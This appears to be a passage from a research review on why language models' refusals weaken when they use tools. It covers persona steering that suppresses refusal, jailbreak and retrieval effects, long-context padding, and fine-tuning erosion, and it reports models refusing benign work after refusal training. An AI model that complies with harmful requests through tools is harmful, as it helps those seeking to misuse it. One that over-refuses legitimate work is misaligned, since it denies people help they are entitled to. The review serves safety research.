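The warning lowered harmful calls in three models but raised them by 15 points in Qwen2.5-3B. With both defences in place, that model still made more harmful calls than with neither. The rise is too large to be sampling noise, but Nawal and colleagues don't explain it. The rise fits the earlier finding that even neutral instructions can lower refusal in some models, though the other Qwen model made fewer harmful calls with the warning.

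The sentence in the tool description lowered harmful calls by 6 to 11 points in all four models. This suggests that models don't treat a schema only as a signal to act, since the sentence was part of the schema. It doesn't show that a warning works better in a tool description than in a system prompt, because the two texts also differed in wording and length.

The "no added defence" condition already included safety advice, because the ordinary system prompt told the model to judge whether each request was appropriate and safe. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a second safety instruction, which may be smaller than the effect of the first. The experiment also omits harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from models using the tool less often for all requests.

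### Following instructions or reacting to unfamiliar text

Safety instructions and encouragement to use tools moved refusal rates in opposite directions in five of the six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested. If unfamiliar text lowered refusal regardless of its content, both would have lowered it. Most of the sensitivity to operator prompts therefore looks like ordinary instruction following, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts.

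In one of Claude's runs, the request used a known jailbreak technique and the system prompt encouraged tool use. In its reasoning, Claude identified the manipulation and resolved not to help bypass security. But it then decided that it should still use its legitimate tools and let their access controls determine whether the user had permission. It requested four production secrets, including a database password, and the surrounding software blocked the calls.

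A keyword classifier labeled 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where the model noted a risk and acted anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira call this analysis exploratory because they did not measure the classifier's error rate. The classifier may mistake words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" in legal tasks for reasoning about risk.

A model that refuses because its instructions remind it to may still be affected by distribution shift. Models usually refuse harmful requests in chat without a reminder, so if they need one when they have tools, their refusal training may not have carried over to that setting. This can be tested by keeping the meaning fixed and changing only the form, but not by changing what an instruction asks for.

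Nawal and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind on four proprietary models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, the harmful request was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and the system prompt and tool descriptions were either in English or in the same language as the request. The JSON structure stayed the same. Translating the system prompt and tool descriptions raised harmful tool calls by 6 points in Chinese and by 11 to 12 in the other three languages.

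Since the instructions meant the same in both versions, obedience alone can't explain the rise. Poor comprehension could contribute in Igbo, where the models correctly summarised only 74 per cent of the harmful requests. But in Hindi they correctly summarised 98 per cent, and calls still rose by 11 points. Safety training that worked better with English instructions would explain this, although the experiment changed the system prompt and tool descriptions together and didn't include harmless requests.

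The other experiment changed the language of the answer. The request was in English, the retrieved page was in one of the same four languages, and the system prompt told the model to reply either in English or in the language of the page. Neither instruction encourages compliance. Among requests where a model called the tool under both instructions, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3 per cent in English to 57.4 per cent in the page's language. Chinese and Hindi accounted for most of the increase. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

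This result supports the part of the distribution-shift explanation that concerns unfamiliar outputs. It doesn't hold for every model, since four smaller open models showed no significant increase in harmful answers in Chinese or Hindi and gave fewer in Igbo and Swahili. They often failed to write anything usable in those languages, which lowers the rate of harmful answers without making a model better at refusing.

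Changes of form thus altered harmful behavior by roughly 6 to 12 points in the proprietary models, apart from the answers in Igbo and Swahili. In Cartagena and Teixeira's comparison, changing what the operator asked for moved the rate of safe runs by 21 to 57 points. The models and measures differ, so these figures can't be used to divide the total effect between form and content. They do suggest that familiarity matters, but that when an operator prompt changes behavior a lot, the change is mostly due to the prompt's content.

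### When the role is a personality

A role can describe a job, such as "You are the office assistant of Marlow Ltd", or a character who does whatever people ask. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the effect of such a character inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without tools. They wrote eight system messages calling for a compliant personality and eight calling for the opposite. They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets as a persona direction, and added it to the models' activations while the models responded to 313 harmful prompts.

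Refusal fell from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent in Llama and from 69.0 to 31.9 per cent in Qwen. However, 56 per cent of Llama's steered replies were incoherent, and only 42 per cent genuinely complied. The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction in both models, with cosines of −0.18 and −0.28, so adding it doesn't simply subtract the refusal signal.

Zhong and Li argue that a compliant persona leaves the model's refusal signal intact but stops it from reaching the output. Their main evidence is that refusal in Llama returned to 96.8 per cent when they removed the persona direction at layer 20. But they had added the direction at that same layer, so removing it mostly undid their own intervention. We would therefore expect refusal to return no matter where in the model the persona acts.

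In their other, more informative test, adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona direction, left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6 per cent. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8 per cent, and at two late layers to 65.5 per cent. This supports an effect in the late layers, but an intervention strong enough to make most replies incoherent may act differently from a sentence in a system prompt.

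*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured how often three models, again without tools, complied with borderline requests when given different persona instructions in words. Removing the refusal direction raised compliance from 75 to 100 per cent in OLMo, from 90 to 100 in Qwen and from 70 to 95 in Llama, and it almost eliminated the differences between personas in OLMo. Personas may therefore affect compliance partly by changing how strongly a model refuses. This is weak evidence, though, because no difference between personas can remain once a model complies with every request.

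The relation between a persona and refusal may also depend on the kind of network. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that the direction a role-play framing adds to a harmful prompt pointed away from refusal in every non-transformer model tested, but towards it in the transformers, the type of network that includes Llama and Qwen. Zhong and Li used a different kind of persona and found a slightly negative relation in two transformers, so the type of persona probably matters too.

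These results suggest that telling a model to be compliant is riskier than giving it a job. In the Marlow prompt, the main concern is the sentence that orders the assistant to carry out employees' requests, not the one that names its role.

### Harmless text at great length

A tool output can affect refusal through its length, its topic or the distance it puts between the request and the reply. An attacker can also plant instructions in the output, but that is a different problem because the user's request is then usually innocent. When the output is harmless but the user's request is harmful, the model has to keep refusing the request despite everything else in the prompt.

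In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context length by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks, and up to 800,000 for one model. They used 44 tasks with hints and step-by-step instructions, so that the models could complete them when there was no padding. In the main comparison, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

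Refusal did not move in a single direction:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40 per cent with 200,000 tokens. At 800,000 tokens its refusal rate was lower again.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 per cent and then refused less. The paper's abstract puts its rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10 per cent, while the results section describes it as half the starting rate.
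- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less up to 50,000 tokens, then much more as the prompt approached its limit of 128,000.
- GPT-5 refused at a consistently high rate whatever the length.

Random tokens are about as unlike chat refusal data as text can be. If unfamiliar input generally lowered refusal, this padding should have lowered it in all four models, but it clearly did so only in Grok. Pan and colleagues' far shorter padding control also had little effect on the harm signal in two of three models. Long or unfamiliar input can therefore affect refusal, but it doesn't reliably reduce it.

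A change in refusal at this length may have nothing to do with safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent with 200,000 tokens of padding, and Grok's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. Grok's lower refusal rate didn't make it more dangerous in practice, because it could no longer carry out the harmful tasks.

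They also compared types of padding and two positions for it, but these results measure how much of a harmful task the model completed, not how often it refused. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most with unrelated fiction, followed by encyclopedia articles about the task's general subject, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Grok showed no clear pattern. In both models, performance fell faster when the padding came after the task than before it, possibly because this put the instructions further from the reply.

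The second position is closer to real tool use, since most tool outputs arrive after the request. But Hadeliya and colleagues put all the padding in the prompt and none in a tool output. A model may treat 50,000 tokens from a user differently from the same text in a message marked as coming from a tool, and the study did not measure how this difference in placement affects refusal.

### Retrieved pages and their subject

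Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, studied real tool outputs but did not isolate their effect. They compared five models' refusals with access to Wikipedia or the open web against the same models' refusals without retrieval. They also added a safety prompt that told the model to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The table averages the refusal rates, in per cent, for two sets of harmful requests. Its figures come from the version of the experiment that used the same agent software for both sources.

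| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.0 | 65.0 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93.0 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 69.5 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.5 | 69.0 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.0 | 75.5 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 83.5 |

Refusal fell by 9 to 28 points with retrieval from Wikipedia, but switching from Wikipedia to the open web lowered it by no more than another 4. Adding a safety prompt raised refusal in eight of the ten comparisons, though never quite to its level without retrieval, so Yu and colleagues' conclusion that safety prompts fail to prevent the decline is too strong for these figures.

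They also report that on questions designed to reveal social bias, retrieval lowered refusal in several models as far as removing the model's refusal direction did. But on both sets of harmful requests, every model refused more often with retrieval than with its refusal direction removed, sometimes by a wide margin.

The comparison can't show that the retrieved text caused the decline, because adding retrieval also added a tool, agent software and new instructions. Listing tools lowers refusal even when a model returns only prose. Yu and colleagues found that the depth and accuracy of retrieval made little difference. They take this to mean that the mere presence of retrieved text changes behavior, but the effect could also begin before any text arrives. Testing an agent whose searches always return an empty page would help distinguish these explanations.

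Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, varied the content more directly, using pages that ranged from opposing a harmful request to directly helping with it. Even pages that opposed the harmful behavior or warned about its risks raised harmful compliance by an average of 25 per cent compared with no retrieval. According to Nawal and colleagues, a page must be relevant to have this effect.

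A relevant page can make a harmful request easier to answer, even if the page's author disapproves of the request. Suppose the employee asks the assistant how to find Dana's home address, and the tool returns an article warning people what strangers can learn from public records. The model can then summarise the article instead of producing the information itself. The page adds text, but it also changes the task, and changing the task is different from making the request look unfamiliar.

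This finding is consistent with the small effect of retrieval accuracy, because a search prompted by a harmful request will usually return something on the subject, even if it isn't the best page. It is also consistent with the uneven effects of padding, because random tokens and general encyclopedia articles contain little that a model could use in an answer.

In a study by Nawal and colleagues, an unfamiliar language in the tool output did not make harmful answers more common overall. They kept the request in English and translated only the retrieved page into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The average rate of harmful answers fell by 0.9 points in four small models and by 3.1 points in four proprietary ones.

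Refusals fell from 49 to 43 per cent of all answers in the proprietary models and from 22 to 14 per cent in the small models. In the proprietary models, 9 per cent of answers to the translated pages cited language difficulties instead of refusing. An automated judge classified the answers, and the two groups of pages may also differ in how easy they were to understand. The result is compatible with unfamiliar output having a modest effect on refusal, but not with it consistently increasing harm.

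### Refusals that don't last

In a long task, a tool-using agent may initially refuse a harmful request but later complete it unsafely. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures the share of runs in which this happens as the post-refusal failure rate.

The share of initial refusals that later failed was at most 10 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. It was 47 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 52 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60 per cent for Mistral Large 3. A model's initial refusal rate doesn't fully predict how long its refusals last. GPT-4o initially refused 57 per cent of harmful runs, but more than a quarter of those refusals later failed. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused 76 per cent, and only 8 per cent of those refusals later failed.

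These runs combined a longer context with continued pressure to comply, so persuasion alone could explain the failures. The models still differed as strikingly as in the padding experiment, so it is risky to infer from a short test, or from another model, how reliably an agent will keep refusing during a long task.

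## Whether refusal training carries over to tool calls

Changing a model's training data tests the distribution-shift explanation more directly than changing its prompt. If models make harmful calls because their refusal examples came from chat, adding more chat refusals should do little to stop those calls, while adding refusals in tool format should stop many of them. Training small open models on refusals in tool format does stop many harmful calls, but training on plain-text refusals also works in some models, which a strict version of the explanation wouldn't predict.

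### Eighty refusals in plain text

Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 160 examples. Half paired a harmful request with one of eight short refusals, and half paired a harmless instruction with an answer written by GPT-4o. No example contained a tool definition, call or output. Training was brief, at about 60 weight updates. They then gave each model the web-fetching tool again and counted its calls on 296 harmful requests that weren't in the training data. For comparison, they also asked each model to summarise the same pages. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model called the tool.

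| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Benign, before | Benign, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 0.0 |

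Harmful calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in the three models at the top of the table, which kept nearly all their benign calls. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is ambiguous because the model also lost about a fifth of its benign calls. The other three runs provide no evidence about refusal, because Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether and Qwen wrote the tokens for a tool call over and over.

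The drops in the top three models are much too large to be explained by the choice of test requests. However, Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They also used the same settings for all seven models. A lower learning rate might have prevented the failed runs, so those failures aren't evidence that refusals can't carry over in Qwen or Granite. The pilot shows that training on plain-text refusals can reduce harmful tool calls, but not how often it will.

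Steering along the direction for written refusals also reduced calls most in Mistral-Nemo, then in Hermes, and only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B. With three usable training runs, the match could be a coincidence, but it fits the view that refusing in words and withholding a call are more strongly linked in some models than in others.

### Why the plain-text result is hard to interpret

The pilot is evidence that refusals learned in prose can affect tool calls. They may carry over only partly, since Llama-3.1-8B still called the tool for half the harmful requests. The published results cover only tool calls, so they don't show whether the tuned models refuse more often in chat.

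Meta presumably trained Llama-3.1-8B on far more than 80 chat refusals, and the model still called the tool for 70 per cent of harmful requests, so it is unclear why another 80 would make a difference. Perhaps later training had weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and the new examples restored it. Or perhaps they made the model more likely to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

Kim and Kim give some reason to suspect overcaution. When they trained a base version of Llama-3.1-8B on stock refusals without reasons, it answered only 48 and 44 per cent of their two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The refusals in the pilot were also short and formulaic, and asking for a summary of a page is too easy a test to reveal overcaution of this kind.

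Nawal and colleagues had already written a harder test of 296 benign requests, which cover the same topics as the harmful ones but have a protective or educational purpose. Before fine-tuning, six of the seven models called the tool for nearly all of these. The tuned models would still do so if the training had taught them to recognise harmful purposes, but would stop if it had taught them to avoid the topics.

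The read-only tool also limits the conclusion. Refusing to fetch a page is similar to refusing to answer a question, so refusals learned in chat might carry over to this tool more easily than to one that sends an email or moves money. The pilot's reported results also don't show whether models that withheld the call then gave a harmful answer from memory, as the untuned Mistral-7B often did.

### Refusals written for tool use

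Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, trained models on refusals in tool format. They criticise an earlier training set, ToolAlign, because its requests mostly seek information and leave out actions such as sending emails or downloading software. They built their own data in four steps:

1. They wrote out sequences of up to five abstract actions that a harmful project might need, such as searching the web and then managing files. After manual checks, they kept 240 sequences.
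2. They replaced each abstract action with specific tools, each with working code and a schema. A web search could use any of several search engines, for example.
3. Language models wrote harmful requests that needed those tools, along with benign requests based on the same sequences. Some of the benign requests were borderline, such as legitimate security testing.
4. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals of the harmful requests, while Mistral Large carried out the benign ones in a simulated environment. The researchers discarded requests that received the wrong kind of response.

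Because harmful and benign requests use the same tools, a model can't learn to refuse or act based on the schema alone. The complete dataset has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from existing tool-use datasets.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on 176 harmful and 176 benign AgentHarm tasks. Functionary is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer retrained for tool use. The task score measures how much of the benign tasks a model completes, and all figures are percentages.

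| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Benign refused, before | Benign refused, after | Benign task score, before | Benign task score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 69.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8 | 88.6 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 45.9 | 53.5 |

The training greatly increased refusals of harmful tasks and modestly increased refusals of benign ones. A prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests was much less effective, raising refusal to 44.3 per cent in Qwen and 61.4 per cent in Functionary, but to only 0.6 per cent in Ministral. Adding the same prompt after training raised Qwen's refusals of harmful tasks to 97.2 per cent, but also raised its refusals of benign ones to 29.0 per cent.

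AgentHarm supplies its own synthetic tools, so the gains extended beyond the environment Zhang and colleagues built. This is only a partial test of transfer to unseen tools, because many of AgentHarm's tools probably do jobs similar to those of the training tools. The trained models refused about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused 86.4 per cent of the harmful tasks. They may have learned to copy Haiku, which already refused well with tools, but that would not explain how Haiku learned to do so.

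Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the dataset to see which ones mattered for Qwen. Without the harmful requests and their refusals, the model lost most of its safety gains. When they removed the benign requests instead, the model refused more benign tasks, and its score on them fell to about 35 per cent.

### The missing comparison with chat refusals

*AgentAlign* attributes the original failure to distribution shift. It notes that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused nearly 90 per cent or more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a text-only benchmark, but less than 20 per cent of those in AgentHarm. But the two benchmarks differ in what the user asks for as well as in whether tools are present. Training on AgentAlign might help because it shows models what harmful actions look like, whatever the format.

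The ablation compares refusals in tool format with no refusals, so it shows that tool-format refusals work but not whether they work better than the same number of chat refusals. Given the results of the plain-text pilot, chat refusals might have achieved some of the same improvement.

ToolSafety, a dataset that Xie and colleagues released in 2025, could help fill this gap. According to *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), it contains 15,569 multi-turn conversations in which an agent should refuse or take care. The system prompts include JSON tool schemas, and the conversations include tool calls and their results. About 40 per cent of the conversations contain a call to a tool with a valid schema in the prompt.

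Researchers could train one model on the refusals from such a dataset and another on the same refusals with only the schemas removed, then test both on new tools. Any difference in harmful calls would come from the format of the training examples.

### Learning to act can weaken refusal

Training on ordinary tool use may make a model less likely to refuse harmful tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on benign demonstrations of web browsing or writing code, then gave them harmful tasks in the same field. The table shows the percentages of harmful tasks that each model completed and refused, before and after fine-tuning.

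| Model and field | Completed, before | Completed, after | Refused, before | Refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 24 | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27 | 54 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14 | 57 | 3 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43 | 66 | 15 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63 | 72 | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58 | 86 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30 | 42 | 40 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50 | 78 | 20 | 3 |

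Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but part of the increase reflects greater skill. Before fine-tuning, none of the three web agents completed more than 6 per cent of the benign web tasks. Qwen's completion rate on harmful web tasks rose by 43 percentage points even though it refused more of them.

A fall in refusal is better evidence of erosion, and refusal fell sharply in four of the eight cases. Llama-3.1-8B refused far less in both fields, and GLM-4-9B and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused far less when writing code. In the other four cases, the model either refused few tasks to begin with or, like GPT-4o-mini, changed little. Benign training therefore sometimes weakens refusal considerably.

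The opening words of Llama's replies suggest how this happens. Before fine-tuning, every refusal on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave high probabilities to words that start carrying out the task, much as the tool call scored higher than the apology in the earlier example of three possible openings.

Hahm and colleagues then forced the fine-tuned Llama to begin every reply with "I can't". It refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on benign web tasks fell from 22 to 10 per cent. On harmful code tasks, its refusal rate rose only from 3 to 11 per cent. The opening words evidently affect whether a model refuses, but forcing them doesn't always produce a refusal, and it doesn't make the model better at judging which tasks to refuse.

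They therefore developed Prefix Injection Guard (PING), which searches for better openings. A language model proposes new openings over 20 rounds, and the search favours those that increase refusal of harmful tasks while preserving performance on benign ones. PING raised refusal by an average of 68.3 per cent for web agents and 44.6 per cent for code agents, while reducing performance on benign tasks by only 1.8 per cent.

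Like SafeKeep, PING works without changing the model's weights. A fixed opening can produce such selective refusals only if the fine-tuned model can still tell many harmful tasks from benign ones. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the model's decision to act more than its ability to recognize harm.

### Erosion has to affect tools more than chat

The main experiment by Hahm and colleagues covers only harmful agent tasks, so it doesn't show whether benign fine-tuning also made the models less likely to refuse in conversation. If fine-tuning lowered refusal equally in both settings, it would not explain why models refuse more in chat than with tools.

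Some erosion seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from tool-use data specifically. Hahm and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on mathematics and medical questions made models more harmful. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared several fine-tuned models, including one trained on an ordinary tool-use dataset called ToolACE. All became worse by a similar amount on tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but kept their general knowledge. Their rates of agentic misalignment differed clearly.

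A model's general safety can therefore get worse without a matching change in how it behaves as an agent. But none of those tests measures whether a model refuses a harmful user request, so they can't show whether ToolACE weakened refusal in chat, in tool use or in both.

Functionary, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with additional tool-use training, also complicates the erosion account. It refused 52.8 per cent of harmful AgentHarm tasks before Zhang and colleagues retrained it, whereas Pan and colleagues found that the original Llama-3.1-8B refused only 5 per cent of 176 harmful AgentHarm requests. We would expect the opposite if more tool-use training always meant less refusal. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool-use training, because the prompts and scoring methods differed and Functionary's developer may have added safety data.

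### An experiment that would separate the two causes

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out through a tool call because its training lacked examples of refusing with tools, because tool-use training weakened the refusals it learned in chat, or both. Most existing experiments can't separate these causes because they start from released models, which have usually already had both chat refusal training and tool-use training. Fine-tuning such a model can show that tool-use training can weaken refusals or that training on new refusals helps, but it can't show what caused the original gap.

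Researchers could separate them by extending the earlier proposal to test a checkpoint from before tool-use training. They would make several copies of the checkpoint, give each a different kind of additional training, and measure refusal in plain chat and under tool exposure.

| Additional training | Prediction if refusals with tools were missing | Prediction if tool-use training erodes refusal |
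|---|---|---|
| None | gap already present | no gap |
| Ordinary tool use | gap changes little | gap appears |
| Ordinary tool use and chat refusals | gap remains | gap may be smaller |
| Ordinary tool use and refusals with tools | gap closes | little or no gap |

Training on refusals with tools should help on either account, so the gains from AgentAlign don't distinguish between them. The first two rows are the most informative, and they allow for both causes at once. Suppose the original checkpoint refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests in chat and 75 per cent when the prompt lists tools. After ordinary tool-use training, it refuses 93 per cent in chat and 40 per cent with tools. The gap was 20 points before tool-use training and grew by 33 points during it, to 53.

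The chat-refusal copy would follow up on the pilot. If including chat refusals in tool-use training kept the gap small, models wouldn't need to see refusals in every tool format, only enough examples to keep refusing. If refusal with tools still collapsed, the model would have learned to treat chat and tool prompts differently.

Each copy would need the same amount of training, and the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several random seeds. The tests should include new tools, new kinds of harm and benign requests on sensitive topics. Otherwise a general reluctance to use tools could look like successful refusal training, as it would in Granite and Mistral-7B. Nawal and colleagues suggest a related comparison between training on written refusals, on decisions about tool calls, and on both, with equal budgets.

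AgentAlign's ablation comes close to one part of this design. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen only on ordinary tool use, leaving out the harmful requests, and its score on harmful tasks returned to near its original level. This is weak evidence that benign examples erode little refusal, because Qwen originally refused only about a fifth of the harmful tasks.

### Reasoning before the call

Rodríguez and colleagues switched extended reasoning off where they could, so the gap they measured might be smaller in models that think before they act. But prompting a model to reason seems to help very little. Zhang and colleagues tested two methods, telling models to work through the task step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) or to reason before each action (ReAct). The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each model refused.

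| Model | No reasoning prompt | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8 | 53.4 | 58.5 |

The largest increase was 10 of the 176 tasks. ReAct also made Qwen more capable, raising its score from 53.4 to 69.3 per cent on benign tasks and from 41.9 to 47.8 per cent on harmful ones, even though it refused slightly more of the harmful tasks. A general instruction to reason can help a model both question a harmful task and plan it. These were small models that had to be told to reason, so models trained to reason at length might respond differently.

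In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to reason about safety. Their method, MOSAIC, has the agent make a plan, check whether it is safe, and then either act or refuse. Refusing is one of the agent's available actions, much like the `decline_request` function suggested for the office assistant. During training, the method compares pairs of complete runs and rewards the better one, which can capture differences that scoring each run separately would miss.

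In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Phi-4, using benchmarks that differed from the training data, MOSAIC reduced harmful behavior by up to 50 per cent. It also raised refusal of harmful tasks by more than 20 per cent in tests with planted instructions, while performance on benign tasks stayed level or improved. Because MOSAIC adds a safety check, a refusal action and new training together, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning. The same training without the safety check would be a useful comparison.

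Training may need to cover the model's decision as well as its reasoning, because a safety check is useful only if the model acts on the result. The agents that Zhou and colleagues studied often failed to do this.

### Bringing the request back into view

Models that process images also refuse less when they use tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found higher rates of failed refusal with tools across three benchmarks. Developers had trained some of the models specifically as agents, so agent training by itself evidently doesn't guarantee that refusal carries over.

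The paper suggests that the model refuses less partly because the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool outputs accumulate, and partly because the model focuses on reporting what its tools have found in the image. Repeating the original request and image just before the final reply restored some of the lost refusals.

This remedy requires no new refusal examples, so at least part of the problem must come from how the model uses the text in its context, not from an inability to refuse after using tools. A lack of suitable training could still be the underlying cause, since a model trained on refusals after long tool outputs might learn to keep track of the original request without a reminder. The paper recommends training models under tool-using conditions.

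### What developers report about current models

Developers now test how models handle harmful requests to agents before releasing them. Anthropic published system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. In them, it reports tests of malicious use involving agents that write code or operate a computer.

The card for Sonnet 5 reports that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model refuses malicious cyber-related requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater caution about the whole subject, a concern that also applies to the plain-text pilot. Sonnet 5 also tends to raise concerns earlier in conversations, for example by asking what a requested item is for before it starts work. When an agent asks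 first, it can avoid an action that a later refusal couldn't undo.

An agent that refuses more often after a safety reminder isn't necessarily showing a weakness specific to tools, because reminders also help some current models in ordinary chat. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt than with no system prompt. Anthropic reports a similar improvement in the card for Mythos 5.1, which responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

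These tests measure how safety changes from one model to the next, but they cover chat and agent use as separate areas and don't isolate the effect of adding tools to the same request. Developers are in the best position to measure that effect because they know what each checkpoint was trained on.
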